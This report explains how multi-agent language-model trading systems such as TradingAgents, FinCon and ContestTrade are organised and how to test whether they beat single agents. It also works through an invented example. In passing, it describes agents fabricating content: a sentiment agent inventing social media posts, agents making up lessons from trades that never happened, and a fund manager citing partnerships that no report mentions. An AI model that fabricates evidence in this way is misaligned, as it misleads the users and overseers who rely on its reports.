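# Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems in Finance and the Evidence That They Improve Decisions

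## What is a multi-agent system in finance, and what would count as a better decision?

A multi-agent system in finance is software in which several AI agents share the work behind a financial decision. One agent may read company filings, another may follow the news, and a third may study past prices. A fourth may then weigh their reports and decide whether to buy. Researchers began publishing such systems in 2023, and many copy the structure of an investment firm, with analysts, traders, risk managers and someone in charge. Firms divide this work because no one person can do it all, so perhaps software should divide it too.

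A firm hires several analysts partly because they know different things and each has limited time. These reasons apply less to a team of agents, which often run on the same language model, with the same knowledge in every role and no fatigue. Whether the team decides better than one agent is therefore an open question, and much of the difficulty is in designing a test that could answer it.

### One agent and several

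An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a model that does the reasoning, a set of tools such as web search or code execution, a memory, and a rule that turns the history into the next action. At each step the agent reads its history, picks a tool, receives the result and adds it to the history. A trading agent might fetch an earnings report, run a calculation on it, look up the share price and then issue an order to buy, hold or sell. Everything the model can read at one moment is its context, which has a limited length.

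A multi-agent system, or team, consists of two or more agents with separate contexts that exchange messages or contribute to a common decision. The separate contexts matter more than the agents' job titles. If a user tells one model to write as an optimist, then as a pessimist, then as a judge, it writes all three parts from the same text, even though the result looks like a debate. Kim and colleagues count this as a single agent because one model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it stops to criticise its own work. In a team, one agent's findings reach another only through messages, which usually leave something out.

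Some systems are hard to classify as single-agent or multi-agent. FinAgent, a trading system from *A Multimodal Foundation Agent for Financial Trading* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), has five modules, which gather market information, store memories, connect news to price moves, review past trades and make the decision. Several of these modules send the model their own prompts, so they could count as separate agents. But FinAgent's designers call it one agent, and it fits Kim and colleagues' definition of a single agent reasonably well, since the modules run in sequence towards one decision. *FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) more clearly describes a team. Each analyst agent reads a single type of source, and a manager agent, meaning one that assigns work to others or weighs their reports and decides, chooses the trade from the analysts' condensed findings.

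Researchers proposed teams of trading agents as early as single ones. In September 2023, *TradingGPT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed agents with different appetites for risk that would debate the stocks they had in common, but the work had only reached prompt design and reported no trading results. Two months later, the same five researchers and four others published *FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a single agent with a layered memory in which daily news fades faster than annual reports. *FinAgent* followed in February 2024 and added price charts to the text and numbers. That July, *FinCon* argued that *FinMem* and *FinAgent* required one agent to process too much in a limited context. In December, *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) modelled a whole trading firm, with bullish and bearish researchers who argue before a trader decides.

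The literature has since grown quickly. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) searched for work published up to the end of September 2026 and kept 185 studies. In 80 of them, a system produced trading actions that the researchers tested in a closed loop, such as a simulation or a live market. The other 105 are background, such as studies of models that only classify news. Of the 80, 61 came from a search covering only March to September 2026, but that search used different terms from the earlier one, so the jump overstates the growth by an unknown amount. The 80 include single agents as well as teams.

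### Three jobs and their yardsticks

Some systems answer research questions about companies, such as how a retailer's debt changed over three years and what drove the change. Others forecast a price, an earnings figure or an economic event. The rest trade, choosing positions that result in gains or losses.

Research answers are the easiest to mark because someone can check them against the documents, but deciding which system is better can still require weighing different kinds of error. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) studied the review of credit memos, where a reviewer can miss a defect or flag a sound passage. If a system catches more defects but also raises more false alarms, whether it is an improvement depends on what each error costs the bank.

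Trading involves more than forecasting. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical strategy into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation (deciding how much of each asset to hold) and order execution (placing the orders without moving the price unfavourably). Poor optimisation or execution can undo the benefit of a good prediction. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the benchmarks and found that strong forecasting does not reliably lead to strong trading in live markets. An agent team's success at one step is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform at the others.

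### How to score a trade

The return is the percentage change in an account's value over a period. It means little without a benchmark, which is another way the investor could have used the money, usually buying and holding the same shares or a market index. Investors often state small differences between returns in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point.

Judging a system by return alone rewards recklessness, so researchers also report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The standard deviation measures how widely the returns vary. Suppose an account starts at $100,000 and returns 5%, −3%, −2% and 4% in four successive months, while government bills pay a risk-free 0.2% a month.

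- The average monthly return is 1%, or 0.8% above the bills, and the standard deviation is 4.08%. The monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.8 ÷ 4.08 = 0.196. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the annualised figure, 0.68.
- The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. The account peaks at $105,000 after the first month and sinks to $99,813 after the third, a drawdown of 4.9%.

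Unlike the Sharpe ratio, drawdown depends on the order of the returns. If the last two months were swapped, the Sharpe ratio would stay at 0.68 but the drawdown would shrink to 3%, because the losses would no longer be consecutive. The Sharpe ratio is also unstable when calculated over a short period. Adding a fifth month with a 5% return would raise it from 0.68 to 1.40. Xiao and colleagues treat a ratio above 2 as very good and above 3 as excellent, but a few lucky months can produce a ratio that high.

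A portfolio may also do well merely because the market did. Its market exposure, or beta, is how far it tends to move when the market moves. If the market rises 10%, a portfolio with a beta of 1.5 should rise about 15%. Cao and colleagues define alpha as return in excess of the market's. By that definition, this portfolio has earned five percentage points of alpha, but anyone could have earned the same return by borrowing money to buy more of the index. From here on, this report defines alpha more strictly, as the return left after removing the effects of market exposure and of exposure to broad styles such as small companies or recent winners. By this definition, the portfolio's alpha is zero, ignoring interest.

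Most of the published returns come from backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have traded on past data. A paper account trades with pretend money at real prices as they arrive. Backtests have several known flaws, and language models add another. If a backtest covers dates before the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing, the model may already have learned what happened next. This is a form of look-ahead bias, in which a decision uses information that was not available on its date. Withholding later news from the agent does not remove this bias. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) took the model's cutoff into account when choosing the period for its backtest on Japanese shares, September 2023 to November 2025.

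### The fair comparison

Xiao and colleagues compared TradingAgents with five strategies that don't use a language model: buy-and-hold and four that trade by fixed rules. If TradingAgents does better, the reason may be its division into roles, or it may be that its language model can use the news and the other strategies can't. In the second case, a single agent with the same model and news might do as well or better, even if TradingAgents beat buy-and-hold by a wide margin.

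A fair test compares the team with a single-agent baseline, which is one agent given the same task, underlying model, data, tools and amount of computing, so that only the organisation differs. Kim and colleagues object that earlier comparisons varied prompts, tools and computing budgets along with the architecture, so nobody could tell which of them made the difference. Many papers offer an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much the result changes. An ablation can help show whether a news analyst, for example, is useful to that team. But removing the news analyst usually also removes the news and some of the computing, so an ablation can't replace the baseline.

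Compute is the hardest thing to hold fixed when comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent. TradingAgents makes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls per prediction, so a single agent that answers in one call has far less opportunity to get the prediction right. One remedy is to compare them at matched compute, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed a budget of tokens for intermediate reasoning, then either gave all of it to one agent or split it among a team.

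Tokens are only one measure of what a system uses. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No two designs will match on all six, so experimenters should say which ones count before looking at the results. The amounts need not be exactly equal. An experiment shows a gain for the team if the team outperforms a baseline that used at least as much of each chosen resource. It rules out a gain if the baseline did at least as well while using no more of each. Any other result is inconclusive.

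A second control is to ask one agent the same question five times, independently, and take the most common answer. That answer is often more accurate than the answer from a single run, even though the runs exchange no information. A team of five agents may outperform a single agent for the same reason, with their conversation adding nothing. In trading, this control means running one agent several times on the same morning's data and following the most common decision among buy, hold and sell.

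In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) applied this control to debate, in which agents argue in rounds before a decision, and found that voting alone accounts for most of the gains others had credited to the arguing. They used general language benchmarks that included no finance, but the same calculation applies to financial systems. In their figures as reported by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the average scores over 14 pairings of model and benchmark were 0.670 for a single run, 0.715 for a two-round debate among five agents, and 0.747 for a simple vote of five. Debate's gain of 0.045 over the single run combines a gain of 0.076 from having five answers instead of one with a loss of 0.031 from letting the agents argue (the differences come from unrounded scores). The vote also took less computation than the debate, because it used only the debaters' opening answers.

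Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent team beat a single pass and a repeated-sampling baseline was also available. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against that stronger baseline.

A vote of five may even be too weak a rival. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, a debate makes $KT$ calls, and from the second round on each agent must also read what the others wrote. If each agent reads only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that one debate uses as many tokens as

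$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent attempts, where $r$ is the share of a single attempt's tokens that goes on the answer and not the prompt. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt ($r = 0.5$), that comes to 20. At matched tokens, the debate should face a vote of twenty.

Liu's credit-memo study applies both controls to a financial task. In the first arrangement, one agent checked a memo against six requirements in a single call. In the second, a team of three agents on the same model checked two requirements each, with the wording unchanged and no communication between agents, and used 2.2 to 2.4 times the tokens. The third ran the single agent three times and combined the verdicts. Liu tested these arrangements with four models on 300 synthetic memos with known defects. On the three models that had room to improve, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points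 more of the defects that came with a plausible explanation. It also raised more false alarms on all four models, and an accuracy score that weights missed defects and false alarms equally changed by no more than 0.02.

Running the single agent three times, and flagging a requirement if any run flagged it, scored higher on that measure than the team on two of the four models. Liu treats this comparison as exploratory. The three runs used the same number of calls as the team but more tokens. Under the rule above, they therefore rule out an advantage for the team if the systems are compared at equal calls, but leave the question open if they are compared at equal tokens.

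## How does a team of debating agents reach a trade?

TradingAgents, the simulated trading firm built by Xiao and colleagues, considers one share at a time. Four analysts write reports on it, and two researchers argue about whether it is worth buying. A trader then proposes a trade, three risk agents argue about how much risk to take, and a fund manager makes the final decision.

This example uses an invented company, Orrin Controls, which makes valves for power stations. The figures and the agents' conclusions are also invented. Orrin's shares closed yesterday at $50, and the team manages an account with $100,000 in cash and no Orrin shares.

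### Four analysts and their reports

Each analyst alternates between reasoning and using tools, so it can read some data before deciding what to request next. The fundamentals analyst reads financial statements, earnings reports and records of executives trading their own company's shares. The sentiment analyst searches social media such as Reddit and X and scores how positive the posts are. The news analyst reads news about the company and the wider economy. The technical analyst looks for patterns in past prices and trading volumes, choosing from 60 standard indicators.

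| Analyst | Invented findings on Orrin | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Sales up 12% in a year, but unsold stock up 30%; the share price is 20 times annual earnings | Cautious |
| Sentiment | Average score of +0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, from only nine posts | Mildly positive |
| News | A $90 million order from a utility, signed last week and equal to 15% of annual sales | Positive |
| Technical | Price up 14% in a month; relative strength index at 74 | Rising, perhaps too fast |

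The relative strength index compares a share's recent gains with its recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100. Traders often call a share with an index above 70 overbought, meaning it has risen so quickly that it may soon fall.

These reports conflict. The new order suggests that demand for Orrin's valves is growing, while the unsold stock suggests that customers are buying fewer than the company expected. The analysts don't try to resolve the conflict, because they work at the same time on separate material. Each adds a report with key figures and a recommendation to a shared record, where later agents look up what they need. Xiao and colleagues chose written reports over a long group conversation because details disappear or change as messages pile up. The agents talk freely only in the two debates, and the shared record includes those transcripts.

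The analysts, researchers and trader run on slower, more expensive reasoning models. Cheaper models fetch data, summarise text and turn tables into prose. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview as the reasoning model and GPT-4o as the cheaper one.

### The bull and the bear

Both researchers read all four reports. The bullish one must argue for buying and the bearish one against, whatever the reports contain.

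For Orrin, the bull might open by arguing that the company built up its inventory of valves to fill the utility's order. The bear replies that the inventory figure dates from ten weeks before Orrin signed that order, so a slowdown among ordinary customers is a more likely explanation. In the second round, the bull points out that utilities negotiate for months and that Orrin could have started production early. The bear answers that the reports contain no evidence that it did, and that at 20 times earnings, even a small disappointment could lower the share price.

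The debate can end without either side conceding, because a separate agent judges it. In the paper's design, a facilitator agent decides how many rounds to hold, reads the transcript, picks the view that prevailed and enters it in the shared record. In the public code, Xiao and colleagues let the user set the number of rounds in advance, and an agent called the research manager judges the debate. A developer known as Mai0313 has published a modified copy of that code. In Mai0313's *Research manager*, the judge receives the four original reports along with the transcript, so it can check the debaters' claims against the analysts' findings.

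Suppose Orrin's research manager sides with the bull because the order is large and certain, while any explanation for the unsold inventory is a guess. It recommends buying and notes that the next quarterly accounts should show whether inventory is falling.

The paper's appendix contains a log of a real run, for Apple on 19 November 2024, and its debate follows a similar pattern. Apple's shares cost about 38 times annual earnings. The bull took this as a sign of investors' confidence in Apple's growth, and the bear took it as a sign that any bad news would hurt the price. They disagreed in the same way about share sales by Apple's executives. The log shows tool calls for data by the analysts but none by the researchers, who argued only about what the analysts had found.

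### From a proposal to an approved trade

The trader reads the analysts' reports and the outcome of the debate, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much. It also writes down its reasons for the risk team. For Orrin, it proposes buying 200 shares at $50, which would use $10,000, a tenth of the account. It adds a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to $46. A sale at that price would lose 200 × $4 = $800.

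Next, three risk agents, one risk-seeking, one conservative and one neutral, discuss the proposal, again for a set number of rounds. The risk-seeking agent proposes buying 300 Orrin shares because the price is rising and the order is new. The conservative agent recommends buying nothing until the quarterly accounts appear. It warns that bad accounts could make the shares open at $40, below the stop price, in which case 200 shares would lose $2,000 instead of the planned $800. The neutral agent suggests buying 100 shares now and another 100 if the accounts show the unsold stock falling.

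The fund manager reads this discussion and revises the trader's decision. Here it accepts the neutral agent's plan and approves 100 shares with the stop at $46. The shares cost $5,000, and the planned loss is $400 if the price falls to the stop.

No one has found out why Orrin has so many unsold valves. The research manager chose which explanation to act on, and the fund manager halved the purchase in case it was wrong. This is a sensible way to handle doubt that human investors also use. But the team settled its disagreement by changing the size of the purchase, and it knows no more about Orrin than the four analysts did at the start.

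### What the team keeps for next time

Xiao and colleagues credit part of their results to a "reflective agent", but their paper never describes how it works. According to the documentation for the public code, the software saves every decision in a log. When a user next runs it on the same share, it looks up the return on the earlier trade and compares it with the return on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A model then writes a paragraph on what to learn from the result. The final decision-maker receives recent decisions about that share, along with lessons from other shares.

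If Orrin's shares rose to $52 within a week while the index fund gained 1%, the log would record a 4% return, three percentage points better than the fund. The model might then infer a general lesson, that large orders matter more than unsold stock. But the trade may have been lucky, and the accounts that could settle the question would still be weeks away.

An earlier version gave several agents their own memories. TauricResearch's *Changelog* (2026) reports that agents with empty memories sometimes made up lessons from trades that had never happened. Since April 2026, only the final decision-maker has consulted the log, and only when it has entries.

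### How the public code has changed

TauricResearch, the group through which Xiao and colleagues publish their software, first released the code in June 2025 and has since changed much of what happens within each step, though not the order of the steps. The fund manager is now a portfolio manager, which rates each share as Buy, Overweight, Hold, Underweight or Sell. Overweight means holding somewhat more than usual, so Orrin's reduced purchase might receive that rating. The trader can still choose only buy, hold or sell.

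Some of the changes fixed serious faults in the information the agents used. The sentiment analyst could invent social media posts when its prompt insistently required a report. TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.2.5*, released in May 2026, began supplying it with real headlines and posts before it wrote. Until TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, released that August, the trader did not receive the technical analyst's report, although it was supposed to set purchase and stop-loss prices. The same release stopped the first speaker in a debate from making up an argument for an opponent who had not yet spoken. A milder form of this problem appears in the Apple log, where the bull's opening speech answers what the bear "might" argue.

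Version 0.4.0 also marks a case for review when the software cannot read the portfolio manager's rating. Earlier versions recorded a Hold, which looked like a real decision to do nothing. Other fixes, some in TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.3.1*, kept later information out of historical tests, including company reports dated after the day being tested. The paper's experiments predate the public release, so it is unclear which of these faults affected them.

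The models have changed too, with version 0.4.0 using GPT-5.6 by default for the harder work and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the rest. The division of work between strong and cheap models may also differ from the paper's. In Mai0313's *Setup*, only the two agents that judge the debates use the stronger model, while the analysts, researchers, trader and risk agents use the cheaper one. Mai0313's copy may not match the official code here, but the division affects how to interpret any results, because when the judge is a better model than the debaters, a good decision may be due more to the judge than to the debate.

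Two runs with the same code and settings, on the same share and date, can end in different decisions because a language model's output varies between runs. Xiao and colleagues tell users not to expect their backtests to match any published figure.

### AlphaAgents: debate until everyone agrees

A debate needs a rule for ending it. TradingAgents assigns the two sides in advance and leaves the decision to a judge. *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with no judge, in which the agents talk until they agree. The researchers work at the asset manager BlackRock but present the work as their own, not the company's.

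AlphaAgents has three specialists, all running on GPT-4o, and each receives only the data for its own role. The fundamental agent searches companies' annual and quarterly reports. The sentiment agent summarises Bloomberg news, criticises its own summary and revises it. The valuation agent uses past prices and trading volumes, with a calculator for returns and volatility because language models make arithmetic mistakes. Each specialist recommends buying or selling. If they disagree, they take turns responding to one another's analyses. A coordinating agent makes sure that each speaks at least twice, and it is instructed not to let any one agent decide for the group.

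The researchers write the investor's attitude to risk into each specialist's prompt instead of using a separate risk team. Changing that attitude can reverse a recommendation. For one company, the valuation agent recommended selling for a risk-averse investor because the price was volatile, but buying for a risk-neutral investor because the price was rising. The researchers dropped a third, risk-seeking prompt because its results were almost the same as the risk-neutral ones. A prompt can therefore fail to produce the attitude it describes, which is also a concern for TradingAgents because its risk agents get their attitudes from prompts.

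Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 15 randomly chosen technology shares. The agents used data from January 2024 to pick shares once, on 1 February, and the researchers followed the portfolios for four months. Each portfolio held equal amounts of the shares its agents had chosen, and the benchmark held all 15. For comparison, the researchers also built portfolios from the choices of the fundamental agent alone and the valuation agent alone. They left out the sentiment agent because some companies had too little news.

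With risk-neutral prompts, the team's portfolio earned a higher return and Sharpe ratio than the benchmark and both single-agent portfolios. With risk-averse prompts, all three portfolios trailed the benchmark because the agents avoided volatile technology shares, which did well in that period. The team's portfolio still did somewhat better than either single-agent portfolio and had smaller drawdowns.

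This is weak evidence for debate. The test covers one selection of shares from one sector, over one period in which that sector rose strongly. In the risk-neutral case, the valuation agent chose the benchmark portfolio, so beating that agent was the same as beating the benchmark. The paper describes the fundamental agent's selection as broader than the benchmark, which is hard to understand if the benchmark contained every share on offer. Each single agent saw only its own part of the data, while the team had all of it, so neither agent was a fair single-agent baseline.

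### What debate adds to a set of reports

Xiao and colleagues hope that debate between agents will lead to deeper reasoning and more balanced decisions. Zhao and colleagues also expect it to catch hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Both hopes are reasonable, because an opponent that has also read a company's accounts may find a reason to doubt a positive news story that an analyst reading only the news would have no reason to question.

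AlphaAgents can also run without a debate, with the coordinating agent merging the specialists' findings into a report. The paper includes an example of each procedure, evidently both for the cloud security firm Zscaler. The merged report lists strengths, such as a 13.6% rise in the share price in January, and concerns, such as an operating loss and share sales by directors. It concludes that investors who tolerate risk might buy and cautious ones might wait. In the debate, the agents unanimously recommended that a risk-neutral investor sell.

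The debate turned an inconclusive report into a decision, which a trading system needs. But the debate prompt, unlike the prompt for the merged report, told the agents to reach a consensus. A single agent told to choose would also have produced a decision from the same evidence. It is unclear whether the valuation agent was persuaded or copied the previous message, because its final statement repeats the sentiment agent's almost word for word.

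Debate is also a poor check on numbers that both sides accept. In TradingAgents' Apple log, the technical analyst warned that the shares had been overbought, partly because the relative strength index reached 100 on 5 November. The risk-seeking agent replied that overbought readings signalled momentum, while the conservative agent took them to signal a coming fall. Neither asked whether the readings were right. The analyst's data began on 4 November, so the next day's reading was based on a single price change, and the index is always 100 when the only change is a rise.

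A second indicator in the log, the commodity channel index, had the same problem. It measures how far a price $p$ is from its recent average $\bar{p}$, compared with the average distance $d$ of recent prices from that average:

$$\text{CCI} = \frac{p - \bar{p}}{0.015\,d}$$

With only two prices, the higher one is always exactly $d$ above the average, so the result is 1 ÷ 0.015 = 66.67 however small the rise. The log for 5 November shows this figure, which the analyst described as the start of a strong upward trend. A simple check on the length of the data would have caught both errors, which two rounds of argument would probably have missed.

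The last agent therefore has much to judge and few rules for judging it. TradingAgents has no formula for weighing a news report against a balance sheet and no minimum level of confidence for a purchase. In the Apple run, the fund manager recommended buying. It called the concerns about the high price and the executives' share sales valid but "outweighed" by Apple's strengths, without explaining how it had weighed them. It did not mention the overbought readings. It also cited Apple's "strategic partnerships" as protection against political risk, although none of the analysts' reports or debate speeches in the log mentions any. Unlike the decision on Orrin, its recommendation included neither a number of shares nor a stop-loss price. Another manager could read the same transcript and decide to wait, as the conservative agent advised, and neither decision would be a mistake under the system's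 rules.

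## What other ways are there to organise the agents?

TradingAgents and AlphaAgents use open debate. Other designs restrict which agents can talk to each other, hold discussions only at certain times, or replace discussion with scores and rules. They also differ in how they set the size of a trade.

### A manager with analysts

FinCon, which Yu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, has seven types of analyst that report only to a manager. This removes the 21 possible conversations between pairs of analysts, leaving only their seven with the manager. The system takes in prices, news, company filings, research reports and recordings of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. After a trade, the manager tells the analysts how their findings contributed to large gains or losses.

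When FinCon manages several shares, the manager chooses only the direction of each trade. An optimisation program then sets the weights $w$, the fraction of the account in each share, by maximising

$$w^\top\mu - w^\top\Sigma w$$

Here $\mu$ holds the expected return on each share, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the returns vary and how closely they move together. A "buy" allows a weight between 0 and 1, a "hold" sets it to 0, and a "sell" allows a weight between −1 and 0. A negative weight is a short position, in which the investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. The formula does not include how strong the manager's reasons were, so a confident "buy" has the same effect as a hesitant one.

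FinCon controls risk at two levels. During trading, it monitors conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result on the worst days. If $X$ is the daily profit or loss and $\alpha$ is 1%, then

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = E[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha]$$

Value at risk (VaR) is the cut-off for the worst 1% of days, and CVaR is the average of the results at or below it. Suppose an account's two worst results in the past 200 trading days were losses of $1,800 and $1,200. Those days are the worst 1%, so VaR is −$1,200 and CVaR is −$1,500. If the account then loses $2,200 in a day, the two worst results become −$2,200 and −$1,800, and CVaR falls to −$2,000.

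A sudden fall like this triggers an alert, and the manager trades cautiously that day. On such a short record, a single bad day can trigger the alert, while a month of daily losses of $1,000 would leave CVaR unchanged. FinCon partly addresses such steady losses by also having the manager review its reasoning after any losing day.

The second level of risk control works only in training. FinCon trades through the same nine months of past data four times. After each run, the risk-control component compares the winning and losing trades from the latest two runs, records why one did better, and revises the manager's prompt. The manager passes each lesson only to the analysts it concerns, so the analyst that listens to earnings calls may not receive a lesson about quarterly reports. For Google's shares, the final lessons included buying when recent price momentum was positive, selling when it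 was negative, and giving immediate market signals priority over strong quarterly results.

The system decides how far to change the prompt by measuring how many trading decisions the two runs had in common. For Google, this overlap rose from 47% between the first two runs to 82% between the last two. The manager's behaviour had largely settled, but this does not show that its lessons would suit a different period. During testing, the lessons stay fixed while the CVaR alerts continue.

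### Meetings called when needed

*HedgeAgents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by type of asset. One specialist agent trades Bitcoin, another trades shares in the Dow Jones index, and a third trades currencies. A manager agent divides the money among them. The aim is to hedge by holding assets that are unlikely to fall together. Each day, a specialist summarises prices, news and the results of its analysis tools, looks up five similar cases in its memory, and decides what to trade. On most days, the specialists don't consult each other.

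The agents meet at a budget conference every 30 days. Each specialist reports its profits and makes a case for its share of the money, and the manager estimates the return $\rho_i$ that each is likely to earn. A program then chooses the budget weights $w_i$ that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\rho_i - \lambda_1\sigma - \lambda_2 C$$

where $\sigma$ is the portfolio's volatility and $C$ is its CVaR, written as a positive loss. The two $\lambda$ values set how strongly the system avoids each kind of risk. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A persuasive report can raise the manager's estimate of the return on Bitcoin, but Bitcoin's volatility still counts against it.

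At the end of each investment cycle, the specialists hold an experience-sharing conference. Each presents a past case, the others discuss it, and the system stores the lessons for later use.

The third type of meeting is for emergencies. The manager calls it when prices move by more than 5% in a day or 10% over three days. The affected specialist explains its holdings, what went wrong and what it plans to do. The manager and the other specialists suggest changes, which the specialist considers when it trades. In one example from the paper, Bitcoin had fallen by 10.22% and made up 56.8% of the portfolio. The manager advised against rushing to buy at the lower price. It recommended spreading the money more widely and using options, which are contracts that give the right to trade at a fixed price.

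Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that such meetings need precise triggers, or they will interrupt routine trading. In a test on the first nine months of 2024, HedgeAgents held 36 emergency meetings, about one a week. A 5% daily move is far more common for Bitcoin than for a major currency, so a single threshold may be too sensitive for the Bitcoin specialist and too lax for the currency specialist.

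### Internal contests

*ContestTrade* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) bases agents' influence on market results. The system trades Chinese shares and has two teams of agents, each with its own contest. Data agents read news, accounts, announcements and market data, and each writes a summary of up to 4,000 tokens. Research agents read the best summaries, investigate further with eight tools, and recommend trades. Each research agent starts from a different trading belief, such as that rising shares will keep rising or that they will soon fall back.

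To score a summary, a model reads each observation in it without any other information and rates the shares concerned from −2 to +2. The system multiplies each rating by the share's percentage price change the next day, then adds up the results. Suppose the model rates Orrin Controls, the valve maker from the earlier example, +2 based on one observation, and its shares rise 1.5%. The summary gains 3 points. If the model rates a rival company −1 based on another observation and the rival's shares rise 1%, the summary loses 1 point, leaving a total of 2. The score is available only after the next day's trading, so it can affect only later decisions.

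A forecasting model then uses an agent's scores from the last five days to predict how useful its summaries will be over the next three. It divides the predicted average score by the predicted volatility, much like a Sharpe ratio. The system gives no credit to summaries with negative predictions and fills a limit of 16,000 tokens from the rest. Because summaries often repeat one another, it looks for the set $F$ that maximises

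$$f(F) = \sum_j \max_{i \in F}\; \max(0, \hat{u}_i)\, s_{ij}$$

where $\hat{u}_i$ is the predicted usefulness of summary $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between summaries $i$ and $j$. The sum covers every summary, including those the system leaves out. A useful summary on a new topic raises the total, while a near-copy of one already in the set adds almost nothing.

The research agents compete for capital. Their scores combine recent trading results with marks from a panel of model judges, which assess logic, evidence and awareness of risk but are not shown which agent they are marking. Good marks alone cannot make up for poor trading results. The system predicts each agent's Sharpe ratio over the next five days and divides the capital in proportion to the positive predictions. Three agents with predictions of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.8 would receive 75%, 25% and none of the capital. The system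 then combines their recommendations into one portfolio, cancelling out those that conflict.

Agents in ContestTrade cannot gain influence just by arguing well, as they could in a debate. But a few days of trading reveal little about skill, and a lucky agent may receive more money just as its luck ends. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the rank correlation between predicted and later performance was 0.054 for the data agents and 0.079 for the research agents, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly. The contest therefore provided only a little information about which agents to trust.

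### Language models inside ordinary code

*AlphaCrafter* (Yuan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional program to manage the handovers between agents. The system takes in prices, accounts and news for the companies in a large share index. It uses factors, which are formulas that score every share from its recent data. A simple factor might divide a share's price change over the past month by its volatility.

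The work passes through three stages:

- **Finding factors.** Miner agents propose formulas to suit market conditions, and the program tests them on past data. Among other requirements, the correlation between a factor's scores and the next day's returns must exceed 0.015, and the factor must produce a score for more than 90% of the shares. The program retests stored factors every 90 days and deletes any that fail.
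- **Screening them.** A screener agent describes the current market, such as rising but volatile, and judges which factors are relevant. The program drops those whose recent correlation with returns is weaker than 0.02. The agent identifies near-duplicates for removal, and the program weights the remaining factors by their recent strength.
- **Trading.** A trader agent writes up to three versions of a strategy that buys the highest-scoring shares and, in the American market, shorts the lowest-scoring ones. The program backtests each version. It accepts only those with a return above 8%, a Sharpe ratio above 0.6 and a maximum drawdown below 8%, then trades the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. If none passes, it does not trade.

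Yuan and colleagues argue that fixed procedures make a system's behaviour more consistent between runs and between underlying models. The agents can propose anything, but they cannot override the program's pass marks. However, these pass marks apply to past data, and choosing the best of three backtests favours a strategy that did well by luck. A limit on past drawdown also does not cap later losses. The system's average drawdown exceeded 8% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, market and test that Yuan and colleagues report.

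*Toward Expert Investment Teams* criticises systems that give an agent a job title and a vague instruction, such as to analyse a company's financial statements. Its own system scores 100 large Japanese companies once a month. Code prepares the material for four analyst agents, which study price patterns, financial figures, the text of company reports, and news. A sector agent compares their findings with industry averages, while a macro agent assesses the wider economy. A portfolio manager agent gives each share a final score from 0 to 100. The system buys the shares with the highest scores and shorts an equal number with the lowest, putting the same amount into each.

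The researchers compared detailed and vague versions of two analysts. In the vague version, the technical analyst received a year of daily prices. In the detailed version, it received indicators that code had already calculated, including the distance of the price $P$ from its 20-day average $\mu_{20}$, measured in standard deviations:

$$Z = \frac{P - \mu_{20}}{\sigma_{20}}$$

If Orrin's shares cost $50, and their average price is $46 with a standard deviation of $2, then $Z$ is 2, which is unusually high. Similarly, the quantitative analyst received ratios such as return on equity instead of the raw profit and equity figures.

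The detailed version therefore differs both in directing the agent's attention to particular measures and in doing the arithmetic. Comparing the versions cannot separate these two effects. The researchers attribute much of such systems' performance to how well people prepare the inputs. Such preparation could also have prevented the faulty indicator readings in TradingAgents' Apple run.

### What each agent sees and remembers

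Restricting what agents read keeps their contexts short and their views more independent, but it also makes contradictions harder to detect. FinCon's news analyst cannot mislead its filings analyst, because neither reads the other's work. But only the manager can detect a contradiction between the news and the filings, and it receives only summaries. In *ContestTrade*, by contrast, all the research agents read the same winning summaries, so a mistake in one summary can affect every recommendation. The agents in *Toward Expert Investment Teams* send scores and explanations of at most 100 Japanese characters to the agents above them, which leaves little room for doubts or exceptions.

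Designers must also decide what an agent remembers between decisions. In FinCon, each analyst has a separate memory in which the importance of an item fades with time:

$$\text{importance} = v\,\theta^{\,t}$$

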